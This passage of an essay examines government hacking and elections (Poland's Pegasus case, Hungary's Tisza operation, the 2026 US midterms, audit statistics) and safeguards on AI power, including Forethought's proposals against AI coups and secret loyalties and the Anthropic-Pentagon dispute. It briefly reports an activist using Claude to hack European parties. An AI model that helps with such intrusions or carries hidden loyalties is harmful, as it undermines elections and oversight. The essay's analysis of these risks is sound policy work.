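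Rulers also find it hard to use surveillance to both intimidate a person and gather information from them. A legislator who suspects a phone tap stops discussing plans on the phone, but a tap the legislator doesn't suspect can't intimidate them. Montesinos did both by telling some people that he was filming them and keeping it secret from others.

A town councillor or junior court clerk could once assume that no intelligence service would have an analyst spend a week reading their messages. That assumption is harder to keep once people know that software can do the reading, so they may reasonably fear surveillance even where none is taking place.

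## Hacking and control of elections

Premise 5 depends heavily on whether hacking can decide an election, because voters may still be able to remove a government that has weakened every other check. A government can gain an advantage at three stages of an election. Before the vote, it can hack its opponents to read their plans, leak their messages or disrupt their organisation. During the vote, it can tamper with the lists of eligible voters or the systems that report results. After the vote, it can use true or false claims about hacking to dispute a defeat or defend a doubtful victory.

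Systems that report results are easier to attack than the count itself. In 2014 intruders did not change any votes in Ukraine's presidential election, but they installed software on the election commission's website to announce a false winner. Technicians removed the software shortly before the results came out, yet Russian state television reported the false result anyway.

### Interference, defence and abuse

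Most research on AI and elections concerns hostile actors working against a government, as Ukraine's attackers were. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) found 102 reported cases in 2023 and 2024 of people using generative AI to interfere with or influence elections, up from one in its previous report. The cases affected 41 elections and involved spreading disinformation and harassing politicians. The Centre judged it "very unlikely" (roughly a 10 to 30 percent chance) that disinformation or AI-enabled hacking would fundamentally undermine Canada's next election. These figures do not measure what governments do to their own oppositions.

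Defending an election lawfully takes many of the same people and tools as abusing one. The Centre belongs to an agency that protects government networks, collects foreign intelligence and helps police with authorised operations. Combining these jobs makes sense because people who know how to break into a system know what needs fixing. But a team looking for an intruder in a voter database must be able to read the data, and if it also has permission to make repairs, it can alter the data.

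Suppose a state invites a military cyber unit to test its voter database, and the unit finds a flaw. The unit defends the election if it tells the state, but abuses its access if it keeps the flaw secret and copies the data for the governing party. The search is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, an outsider would need to know whether the database's owner agreed to the search, what happened to any copies and who received the findings.

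### Poland's 2019 campaign

Krzysztof Brejza ran the 2019 election campaign of Civic Coalition, Poland's main opposition group, against the governing Law and Justice party (PiS). The vote was on 13 October, according to DW's *Who hacked Poland's opposition?*. In December 2021 the Citizen Lab reported that someone had broken into his phone 33 times with Pegasus spyware. Ynetnews' *Israeli spyware used in Polish political smear campaign* dates the first intrusion to 26 April 2019 and the last to 23 October, ten days after the vote. PBS's *Amnesty International verifies Polish senator was hacked with Pegasus spyware* reports that Amnesty verified the hacking.

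Whoever controlled the spyware could have read the opposition's campaign plans for almost six months, though no public evidence shows that PiS strategists received them. TVP, the state broadcaster, used doctored versions of some of Brejza's messages to accuse him of running a vitriolic campaign, first in an article on its website on 25 August 2019 and then on air. In December 2023 a Polish court ordered TVP to apologise, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish state TV ordered to apologise over publishing messages of politician* (2023). The judge said the evidence showed repeated use of Pegasus on Brejza's phone from April to October 2019.

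Mateusz Morawiecki, then prime minister, called the Citizen Lab's findings "fake news" and suggested that a foreign intelligence service could have been responsible. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab replied that a government that believed this would be highly irresponsible not to investigate. In January 2022 the PiS leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, acknowledged that Poland had Pegasus but denied that the authorities had used it against the opposition. SecurityWeek reports that the Citizen Lab had also found Pegasus on the phones of Ewa Wrzosek, a prosecutor who opposed the government's changes to the judiciary, and Roman Giertych, a lawyer for opposition leaders.

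The opposition-controlled Senate opened an inquiry, partly to determine whether the 2019 election had been fair, and in September 2023 the inquiry concluded that it had not. After PiS lost power, the lower house started its own inquiry, and in April 2024 the new justice minister told parliament that state agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. That total includes suspects in ordinary criminal cases, so it does not show how many people the agencies targeted for political reasons. Prosecutors charged a former deputy justice minister, Michał Woś, over the use of 25 million złoty from a fund for crime victims to pay for the spyware, but the charge does not address who chose Brejza as a target. Woś denies wrongdoing.

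Brejza believes the hacking influenced the result, according to Notes from Poland. PiS finished about 16 percentage points ahead of Civic Coalition, a gap that stolen messages are unlikely to explain. But it won only 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house, and with five fewer it would have lost its majority. A smear campaign could plausibly have affected five seats, but nobody can separate its effect from that of everything else state television broadcast.

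In October 2023 PiS again won more seats than any other party but lost its majority, and Donald Tusk formed a government in December. Voters could still remove PiS despite the spyware and a friendly state broadcaster. However, if the hacking did decide the 2019 majority, it gave the party four years in government, and the court ruled on the messages only after those years had passed.

### The operation against Hungary's Tisza party

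On 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a landslide that ended Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power (GIJN, *‘I Didn’t Really Sleep’*). Three weeks earlier, the investigative newsroom Direkt36 had published police documents about an attempt to take over the party's computer systems. Telex's *Inside the covert operation to bring down the party* (2026), produced with Direkt36, gives the fullest account.

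In February 2025 someone using the name Henry began messaging a 19-year-old who had volunteered for Tisza as an IT specialist. Henry wanted him to return to the party, report on its internal affairs and help put someone loyal to Henry in charge of its systems. The systems would then collapse "at the right moment". The young man pretended to cooperate and sent screenshots to a colleague who protected those systems. On 13 June Henry told him a list of party activists was about to leak. It appeared online the next day, and Tisza had to close the server its volunteers used to organise.

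On 8 July police searched the premises of both men after an anonymous tip accused them of planning to film children for pornography. They found the messages but no such material. Hungary's domestic intelligence agency, the Constitution Protection Office, had called police leaders about the tip before the responsible department received it. According to a source close to the investigation, the agency later pressed the police not to identify Henry. The agency told the police it had no connection with him. Police captain Bence Szabó went public about the pressure in Direkt36's *Detective with inside knowledge of the operation against Tisza Party speaks up*.

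The documents do not identify Henry or directly prove a state operation. The investigators suspected the secret services partly because they thought nobody else in Hungary could do such work. That reasoning is becoming less reliable as AI improves. For example, the activist who used Claude to hack European parties and news outlets had no help from an intelligence service.

Átlátszó's *Private Intelligence Service linked to minister Antal Rogán may have been spying* (2026) offers another explanation. Its anonymous sources describe a private team of hackers and former intelligence officers who worked against the opposition with support from people inside the agency. One source reports seeing the team run Pegasus, and others say it used AI tools bought on the dark web. If this is right, the government gained some of the benefits of a secret service without an official record of its orders, and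 a review of the agency's files could miss the operation.

After the election, Átlátszó's *Hacker convicted of hacking and blackmail involving explicit images is running counterintelligence* reported that the older of the two men had a 2014 conviction for blackmail and computer fraud and had looked into importing surveillance equipment. A source in the agency said that the agency therefore had legitimate reasons to watch him. One person involved thought the older man might have invented Henry, but Átlátszó presents no proof.

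Official investigations have continued since Tisza took office. Prosecutors extended the case on 4 November to suspected espionage, abuse of office and unauthorised secret surveillance, according to ma.hu's *Kémkedés gyanúja miatt is nyomoznak a Gundalf-ügyben* (2026). On 4 December Magyar, now prime minister, announced the first findings of a review of the agency. He said the agency had regularly worked against Tisza on political orders and had watched him, his relatives and the organisers of the party's demonstrations, RTL.hu's *Magyar Péter* (2026) reports. Orbán's party, Fidesz, denies breaking the law.

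The review was still classified when Magyar spoke, and he hoped a parliamentary committee would release parts of it, according to Veridica's *Viktor Orban ar fi folosit serviciile secrete maghiare în scopuri politice*. Until that happens, the main account of the findings comes from Magyar, who says he was one of the targets and who benefits from discrediting his predecessor.

There is good evidence that someone tried to sabotage Tisza, a leading opposition party, and that an intelligence agency took an unusual interest in the police case. The evidence about who gave the orders is weaker. The operation failed to stop Tisza from winning, and its exposure may have helped the party.

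### The American midterms

On 22 September 2026, six weeks before the US midterm elections, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved a memo on foreign interference. *Hegseth directs Defense Dept. to fight foreigners who "meddle" in U.S. elections* (Caputo and Gibson, 2026) describes its three directives. Cyber Command and the military's support agencies, which include the NSA, were to prioritise keeping foreign actors out of American elections. Defence intelligence agencies were to collect information on foreign threats. Cyber Command was also to work with the Department of Homeland Security against foreign hackers. Officials said the effort would use the most advanced AI capabilities to date.

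Every directive was limited to foreign actors, and none sent troops to polling places, which President Trump had refused to rule out. The Biden administration had given Cyber Command and the NSA a similar task before the 2022 midterms. ABC News' *Hegseth directs military cyber forces to use 'every authorized asset'* (2026) describes the memo as routine. Nothing in the public record suggests the military used it against an American candidate or election office.

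A rule that limits government hacking to foreign targets depends on who decides what counts as foreign. If a Russian group runs a website that an American campaign quotes, investigators may have a good reason to read some messages between the two. The limit would then depend on what the investigators did with the campaign's messages, and the public would not see how they handled them.

The memo drew attention partly because the administration had weakened civilian election security. It had cut about 1,000 jobs at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their elections, and halted millions of dollars in annual funding. CISA published its election security plan only 40 days before the vote, which election officials said was too late, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026). In 2024 the agency ran an election war room to share intelligence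 with state and local officials. In 2026 it was due to be largely absent on election day, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that CISA had "returned to its core mission" of protecting critical infrastructure.

These cuts shift work from an agency that shares its findings with thousands of local officials to agencies that keep most of their work secret. Local officials then have less independent information to check claims from the federal government. The cuts are not evidence of a plan to hack anyone.

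The administration was also trying to obtain state election records. In January the FBI had seized material from the 2020 election in Fulton County, Georgia, a heavily Democratic county. The Justice Department sought voter data from the states and asked 30 state election offices to keep their records from the 2024 election. The department said it was enforcing federal election law, but many state officials objected that it had no right to voters' private details. *Election 2026* (2026), a tracker of election risks from the newsletter America 2.0, reports that by 23 October courts had blocked most of the federal steps affecting voting and counting. At that time, the department was asking courts to hold back results in Alaska and Los Angeles County.

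Election day was fairly quiet. *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized* (Huseman, 2026) reports that the federal confrontation many officials had feared did not happen. According to *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (DiMolfetta, 2026), one state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services, and analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation by 9:30 that evening. A bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at a polling place in Ohio. *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes how faulty equipment in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote.

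Democrats won the midterms decisively. A week before the vote, Trump had said he would accept the results "if they're honest elections" (Stanton, *Three ways Donald Trump appears primed to dispute midterm results*, 2026). The day after the vote, he said he accepted them (News From The States, *Trump accepts the blue tsunami, despite months of election legal battles, threats*, 2026). By 9 November he was saying that the Democrats' wins were not honest and blaming voting machines (Cohen, *‘All about the machines’*, 2026). Some Republicans resisted such claims. An Arizona county official, for example, told fellow party members that election denial had to stop (News From The States, *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results*, 2026).

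Huseman suggests that court rulings, officials' preparations and the size of the Republican defeat may all explain the calm. The administration may also never have intended to intervene. One election is not enough to tell which explanation is right. A lopsided result is a weak test of the safeguards, because a government gains little by disputing a few thousand ballots when its party has lost by far more.

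### Why vote totals are harder to change

A government may need to hack only one phone to read an opposition party's plans, and the intrusion can go unnoticed. Changing a national election result is harder, because the government would have to alter counts in many places by enough to affect the outcome and hide the changes from people who are checking. The United States, for example, has more than 10,000 separate election jurisdictions, about 99 percent of its voters leave a paper record, and every state has a law requiring an audit after the election.

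Suppose malicious software makes counting machines misread 1 percent of ballots. Auditors draw 300 paper ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record. The chance that any one record is correct is 0.99, so the chance that all 300 are correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The audit therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. The result is almost the same whether 100,000 or 100 million ballots were cast.

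The sample does have to be larger when the election is closer. In a race between two candidates, switching one vote changes the gap between them by two. If the reported result is wrong, machines must have misread at least half as many ballots as the reported winning margin:

| Reported margin | Smallest share of ballots misread if the wrong candidate won | Ballots to check for a 95% chance of finding an error |
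|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 5% | 59 |
| 2 percentage points | 1% | 299 |
| 0.2 percentage points | 0.1% | 2,995 |

One error gives auditors a reason to check more ballots and, if errors keep appearing, to count them all by hand. It does not prove that the wrong candidate won, because machines and people make innocent mistakes. Many audits recount whole batches instead of comparing individual ballots, which usually requires handling far more paper for the same confidence.

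AI does little to change this, because even a model that found a flaw in every voting machine in the country could not alter paper ballots that have already been cast. But these ballots protect the result only if three conditions hold.

An audit depends on a paper record that voters have had a chance to check. If a touchscreen machine prints the wrong name and the voter does not notice, the audit will count that vote for the wrong candidate.

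Officials also have to keep the ballots secure from voting until the audit ends, and record who handles them. Anyone who can swap the ballots can make the paper record match a false count. A government that takes the ballots away before an audit can prevent it. The Fulton County seizure could not affect the 2020 result, because Georgia had counted its presidential ballots by hand that year and the seizure came more than five years later. The same seizure a day after a close election would be much more serious.

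Finally, the sample has to be random. If attackers know which districts the auditors will check, they can alter ballots elsewhere, and the chance of missing the fraud rises from 5 percent to 100 percent. Colorado officials guard against this by rolling ten-sided dice in public after the vote to start the random selection.

### Voter rolls and public trust

An audit checks the ballots people cast, so it cannot detect a voter whom officials wrongly turned away. Suppose a region has a million voters and an intruder deletes 10,000 of them from the roll, choosing areas where the opposition wins 80 percent of the vote. If all 10,000 would have voted and none can now do so, the opposition loses 8,000 votes and the government loses 2,000. The government's net gain of 6,000 votes could decide a close race.

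Such an attack would be hard to hide, because thousands of people would complain on the same day. Many places let a voter whose name is missing cast a provisional ballot, which officials count after confirming that the voter is eligible. If half of the 10,000 had their provisional ballots counted, the government's gain would fall to 3,000 votes. Regular backups of the roll also let officials see which names disappeared and when. But these protections require someone to act before the counting deadline, whereas paper ballots can be stored safely until auditors need them.

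A government can also remove voters openly, by matching the voter roll against other records and striking off people it considers ineligible. If it already has the data, it doesn't need to hack anything. Errors in this process can do the same damage as an attack. If software checked 100 million eligible voters and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, 100,000 people would have to prove their right to vote. This is one reason the dispute over federal access to state voter data matters, even if officials only want to find ineligible voters.

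Public trust is even harder to protect, because it depends on whether people believe the count as well as on whether it is right. The faulty machines in New York and Florida needed only repair, but they led to accusations of interference within hours. A leader who wants to discredit a result may find it easier to allege hacking than to carry it out. A careful audit may take weeks and will persuade only people who trust the auditors.

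### Cyber threats as grounds for emergency measures

A claimed cyberattack can also give a government a reason to take over part of an election, postpone it or annul it. Forethought imagines a leader staging an attack and blaming another country, but a government might only need to exaggerate an ordinary one. Election offices face so many attempted intrusions that officials can nearly always find one to cite.

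In December 2020, after Trump lost the presidential election, someone drafted an order for him directing the defence secretary to seize voting machines, partly on the grounds of alleged foreign interference. Trump never signed it. Caputo and Gibson describe a memo from the same month in which Trump's allies proposed searching the NSA's raw intercepts for evidence of fraud. Trump also asked about having the National Guard seize voting machines, and in January 2026 he told The New York Times that he regretted not doing so.

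In a July 2026 speech, Trump accused China of interfering in the 2020 election, which China denied. Hegseth's memo was partly a response to the speech. According to News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they’re wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026), some Democrats feared that the president would use a claim of foreign interference to reject the midterm results, and senior members of the congressional intelligence committees wanted intelligence chiefs to be immediately reachable if he did. His complaints after the vote did not lead to an emergency takeover of the count.

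These claims are hard to judge even when a court decides, as happened in Romania. In December 2024 the country's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won it. Declassified intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok and more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems, but they did not show that anyone had changed the count. The Venice Commission later advised that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone and should state precisely what went wrong and what the evidence is. Supporters of the annulment thought the court had stopped a foreign operation, while critics thought the establishment had cancelled a result it disliked, and both could cite the declassified documents.

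The best evidence of a real attack is technical material that people outside the government can examine, such as server logs and copies of the malicious software. The local officials who run the affected system should be able to say whether the logs match what they saw. Security firms, allied governments and opposition legislators with security clearance can check different parts of the evidence. The number of attempted attacks is by itself a poor measure of the damage, because 85,000 failed attempts may do less harm than one successful intrusion.

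A government's refusal to share evidence of a threat should count against its claim, but it does not prove that the threat is invented, because real intelligence sometimes has to stay secret to protect its sources. Suppose governments let independent experts see the evidence for 80 percent of real threats and 20 percent of invented ones. A refusal is then four times as likely when the threat is invented as when it is real. Someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance that the threat was invented should raise that to 50 percent after a refusal.

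A claim of intrusion also deserves more suspicion if it first appears after the governing party has lost and concerns only places where it lost. An agency that discovers an intrusion in September would normally warn the affected election office and help repair its systems before November, though investigators sometimes discover real intrusions late.

Even a real attack justifies only measures that address the damage. If hackers disable a website that shows polling places, officials can publish the list elsewhere and keep the polls open longer. If they alter a voter roll, officials can restore a backup and offer provisional ballots. Neither attack justifies seizing paper ballots, which are the best evidence of how people voted.

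## Safeguards a government cannot easily remove

A government that wants to entrench itself has reason to remove whatever restrains it. We therefore need to judge a safeguard against political hacking partly by who can remove it, how fast, and whether others would notice.

People outside the government need to notice when a safeguard is being removed so that they have time to respond. If a governing party takes 60 days to repeal a rule that judges must approve hacking, opponents who need 40 days to organise resistance have a chance of stopping the repeal. But if a minister can drop a similar protection from a secret contract in an afternoon, and a journalist finds out a year later, opponents can only start organising after a year of unrestricted hacking.

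| Safeguard | Who can remove it | How fast | Would others notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes and court approval | The legislature can repeal them, and the executive can weaken enforcement | Months for a repeal, days to dismiss an overseer | Yes, unless officials reinterpret the law in secret |
| Public reports on hacking | The legislature if a statute requires them, otherwise the agency | By the next due date | Yes if a report is missing, but not if its figures are false |
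| Supplier contracts that bar certain uses | Both parties together, or the government alone by changing supplier | Hours or days | Only if someone reveals the terms |
| Rules trained into a model | The developer, or anyone able to retrain a copy | Probably days or weeks | Only if outsiders test the version in use |
| Access for legislatures, courts and auditors | The legislature if a statute grants it, otherwise the agency or company | At once, if it is voluntary | Yes, because the people shut out would know |
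| Early repair of election, court and press systems | Nobody can easily undo finished repairs, but funders can stop new ones | Protection fades over months | Often not, because new flaws are hard to see |
| Several AI suppliers instead of one | The officials who buy the systems | One purchasing decision | Usually, except in classified work |

Installed security fixes are the hardest safeguard to reverse, because a minister can't recall a fix that a newspaper, for example, has already applied. Contract terms are among the easiest to remove, and in 2026 they caused a public dispute between the US government and an AI company.

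### Laws, judges and published figures

Legislatures usually debate a repeal in public, so a government can't remove a statute quickly or quietly. But even a law that does well on the six legal questions set out earlier may contain safeguards that a leader can disable alone. A board whose members the president can dismiss might lose its quorum in a day, while a requirement for approval by a judge with a secure post is hard to disable. An expiry date on the hacking power itself also helps, as the lapse of Section 702 showed.

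Public reporting takes few resources, and a missing report is easy to spot if the law sets a due date. False figures are harder to catch, so the courts and the agency should keep separate counts. If courts approved the hacking of 300 devices in a year and the agency reports entering 420, someone has to explain the other 120. Figures on how many targets were legislators, judges or journalists would reveal more than the total. They might also expose a live investigation, so the agency could give them immediately to an all-party legislative committee and publish them a year later.

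### Forethought's proposals

Forethought proposes rules for how governments and companies may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and ways to spread power over AI among more people.

Under the proposed rules, AI systems would obey the law and refuse to help anyone bypass a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty. Government AI would not serve a party's interests, and no single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. These rules could go into laws, contracts or a developer's model spec, which describes how the developer wants its models to behave.

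To enforce the models' rules, independent teams would try to make the models break them, and auditors would search the models and their training data for hidden loyalties. Security would have to hold even against a company's chief executive. For example, several people might have to approve any use of a model without safeguards. Developers would also compute a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training and store it in several places, so that a later check would show whether anyone had altered the model.

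Forethought wants companies to tell officials, auditors and legislators from all major parties what their models can do, who is using them, and for what. It considers contracts between governments and AI companies a particularly promising way to distribute influence, because the contracts can let each side veto dangerous projects.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards but gives several reasons to expect them to help anyway. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. Dropping transparency rules would hurt other powerful people, who might resist. Safeguards that barely reduce productivity leave a leader with few excuses for removing them. Many would-be usurpers may be opportunists, as described earlier, and modest obstacles could deter them. As long as nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful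 people have reason to support protections against it.

That last reason is weak for a leader who already holds office and expects to keep it. The point about terms of service was tested in practice ten months after the report appeared.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for defence users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The fullest public record of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

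In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Amodei told officials that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts.

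Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first would treat Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

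Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

The department's case rested mainly on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company had wanted a role in approving operations, had turned hostile in the press, and had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic replied that it had no objection to that use. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael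 emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their latest draft contract.

Anthropic had little power to enforce the restrictions it was defending. It could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model the department was already running. If officials had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

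### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond first. The law used for this designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin also noted that agencies were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos.

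The Northern District of California's ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. Agencies can still lawfully end their contracts, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, under a 2018 procurement law. In April three judges refused to suspend the designation. In their order, published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they wrote that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict when the likely harm was financial and fell on one company.

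On 25 September the same judges ruled for the government by two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held no bad motive is necessary under the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. It also rejected the free-speech claim because it thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

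Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the department's demands and risking being blacklisted.

Both rulings stand, because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the government cannot enforce Trump's wider ban or stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over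 contractors. The case was still open in November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed smaller panels that sided with the executive.

Forethought was right that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon didn't need to, because it could find another supplier within hours and try to ruin Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that reinstating the measures against it could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. A smaller company might have given in before any judge could help. But the public noticed this attempt to remove a safeguard because Anthropic refused openly. If it had quietly agreed, there would have been no lawsuit or published record.

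### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said it opposed the designation of Anthropic and had asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms. It listed three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

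The published contract text is less absolute. It lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but bars the models from directing autonomous weapons on their own where law or department policy requires human control. The original text also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities. On 2 March the two sides added that the department would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, even with data it had bought. The department also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

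OpenAI argued mainly that it could enforce its limits. The models run only on cloud servers, with safety systems that OpenAI controls, including classifiers that detect forbidden uses. OpenAI staff with security clearances also take part, and the company can end the contract if the government breaks it.

Critics doubted that the limits would hold. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claims about surveillance "misleading at best". *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, argued that an AI model in the cloud could steer a weapon remotely, much as a human pilot steers a drone. The writers are not lawyers, but they consulted a national security law expert, who doubted that OpenAI's staff would have a meaningful role in sensitive operations.

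The writers' biggest complaint about surveillance was that the department could buy Americans' data and have a model analyse it. The March additions dealt with this, but they still depend on the word "intentionally". An agency that collects Americans' messages while looking for foreigners could say it never intended to watch Americans.

Anthropic therefore had firmer restrictions but no way to check whether they were followed, while OpenAI accepted looser wording and kept some ability to see how its models were used. OpenAI's approach protects people better if its classifiers are allowed to block a use that the department considers lawful, but the published text leaves this unclear.

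### How far "lawful use" protects

A contract clause that allows every lawful use forbids only what the law already forbids, so it has the same gaps as the law. It still has some value, because a supplier could cancel the contract over an illegal use without waiting for a prosecutor. The clause also treats every supplier alike, and it becomes stricter whenever the legislature passes a stricter law.

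But American surveillance law has large gaps. The government can generally buy personal data from companies and analyse it without a warrant, apart from certain phone location records. Cost used to limit such analysis more than law did, but Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI model could search a huge database of messages and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. A civil servant could use these scores to decide whom to audit or hack.

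What counts as lawful can also change. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) notes that OpenAI's contract refers to department policies, which the department can revise. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes will not loosen it. Astral Codex Ten's expert considered this a very unusual reading, because the opening clause allows "all lawful purposes". A court might have to settle the dispute, but only if one of the parties sued.

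Officials may also interpret the law in secret. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, lawyers in George W. Bush's Justice Department argued that the president's constitutional powers allowed the mass collection of Americans' phone and internet records without warrants. Under a "lawful use" contract, the government could have cited that opinion to its supplier. Many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the programme, a check that an AI system following the lawyers' opinion would not have provided. Congress eventually ended the programme.

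### Who should set the limits

The government has a strong case that elected officials should set defence policy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but cannot build its products into military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

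It is also reasonable to worry that these limits could slow a military response. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander under missile attack could not wait for that call. An enemy's suppliers would not impose similar limits, so a country that accepted them might fight with slower weapons.

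Anthropic's supporters start from a supplier's right to decline work. The company did not try to stop the Pentagon from buying autonomous weapons or surveillance software elsewhere, and it said it had never objected to a particular military operation. A weapons maker that refused to sell a faulty missile would not be taking over defence policy, and Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because he thought Claude was not yet good enough to control them.

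The stronger argument for the restrictions is that they matter most when public checks fail. A contract clause against mass surveillance may never make a difference in a country with honest courts and an alert legislature, but if the president has replaced the inspectors and the legislature has stopped asking questions, the supplier may be the last outsider able to refuse.

The government's case is much stronger for weapons than for domestic surveillance. Foreign rivals give a country a reason to want faster drones, but less reason to monitor its own population en masse. Elections justify leaving defence to elected officials, but those officials could use domestic surveillance to learn their electoral opponents' plans. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), focused on domestic surveillance in their brief supporting Anthropic and described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies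 already collect.

### Does this only move power to a company?

If an AI company decides what a government may do, power may have moved from elected officials to people voters can't remove. This objection is partly right. A company with strict limits could enforce them against one party and relax them for another, or trade an exception for a favourable regulation. Its executives also have access to the strongest models, and Forethought counts them among the people most able to stage a coup.

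The power to refuse help is much smaller than the power to act. If a government needs Anthropic's help to hack a judge's phone and Anthropic refuses, neither of them reads it. Refusing also gives Anthropic no control over the police or the courts. When a dangerous action requires both parties to agree, each has less power than it would if it could act alone.

This holds only while the company can do no more than refuse. A company that can see every request, change a model in the middle of an operation or switch it off has great influence over a government that depends on it. A government can easily ignore a contract limit if the company can't check compliance, but the means of checking give the company more power. Although the Pentagon called Anthropic the risk, OpenAI's arrangement gives OpenAI more control over daily use than Anthropic had.

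An independent auditor could read the records of how the government uses a model, so that the company doesn't have to. The company would see only enough to keep the system running, and a court could decide disputes about what the contract allows. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* reports OpenAI researcher Noam Brown's argument that people's safety should not depend on trusting either AI companies or spy agencies.

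### What a model can know about an order

Developers can also train a model to refuse illegitimate orders. Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave in a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. A trained rule stays with the model wherever it runs, including on classified networks its developer can't see. Claude does not change once it is in use on such a network, so the rule lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model.

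Developers can change these rules for a government customer, sometimes for good reasons. In 2025 the CDC, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners then arranged for the agency to use the model in a way that suited its work. The same process could remove a refusal that protected an opposition party, and the public probably wouldn't hear about it.

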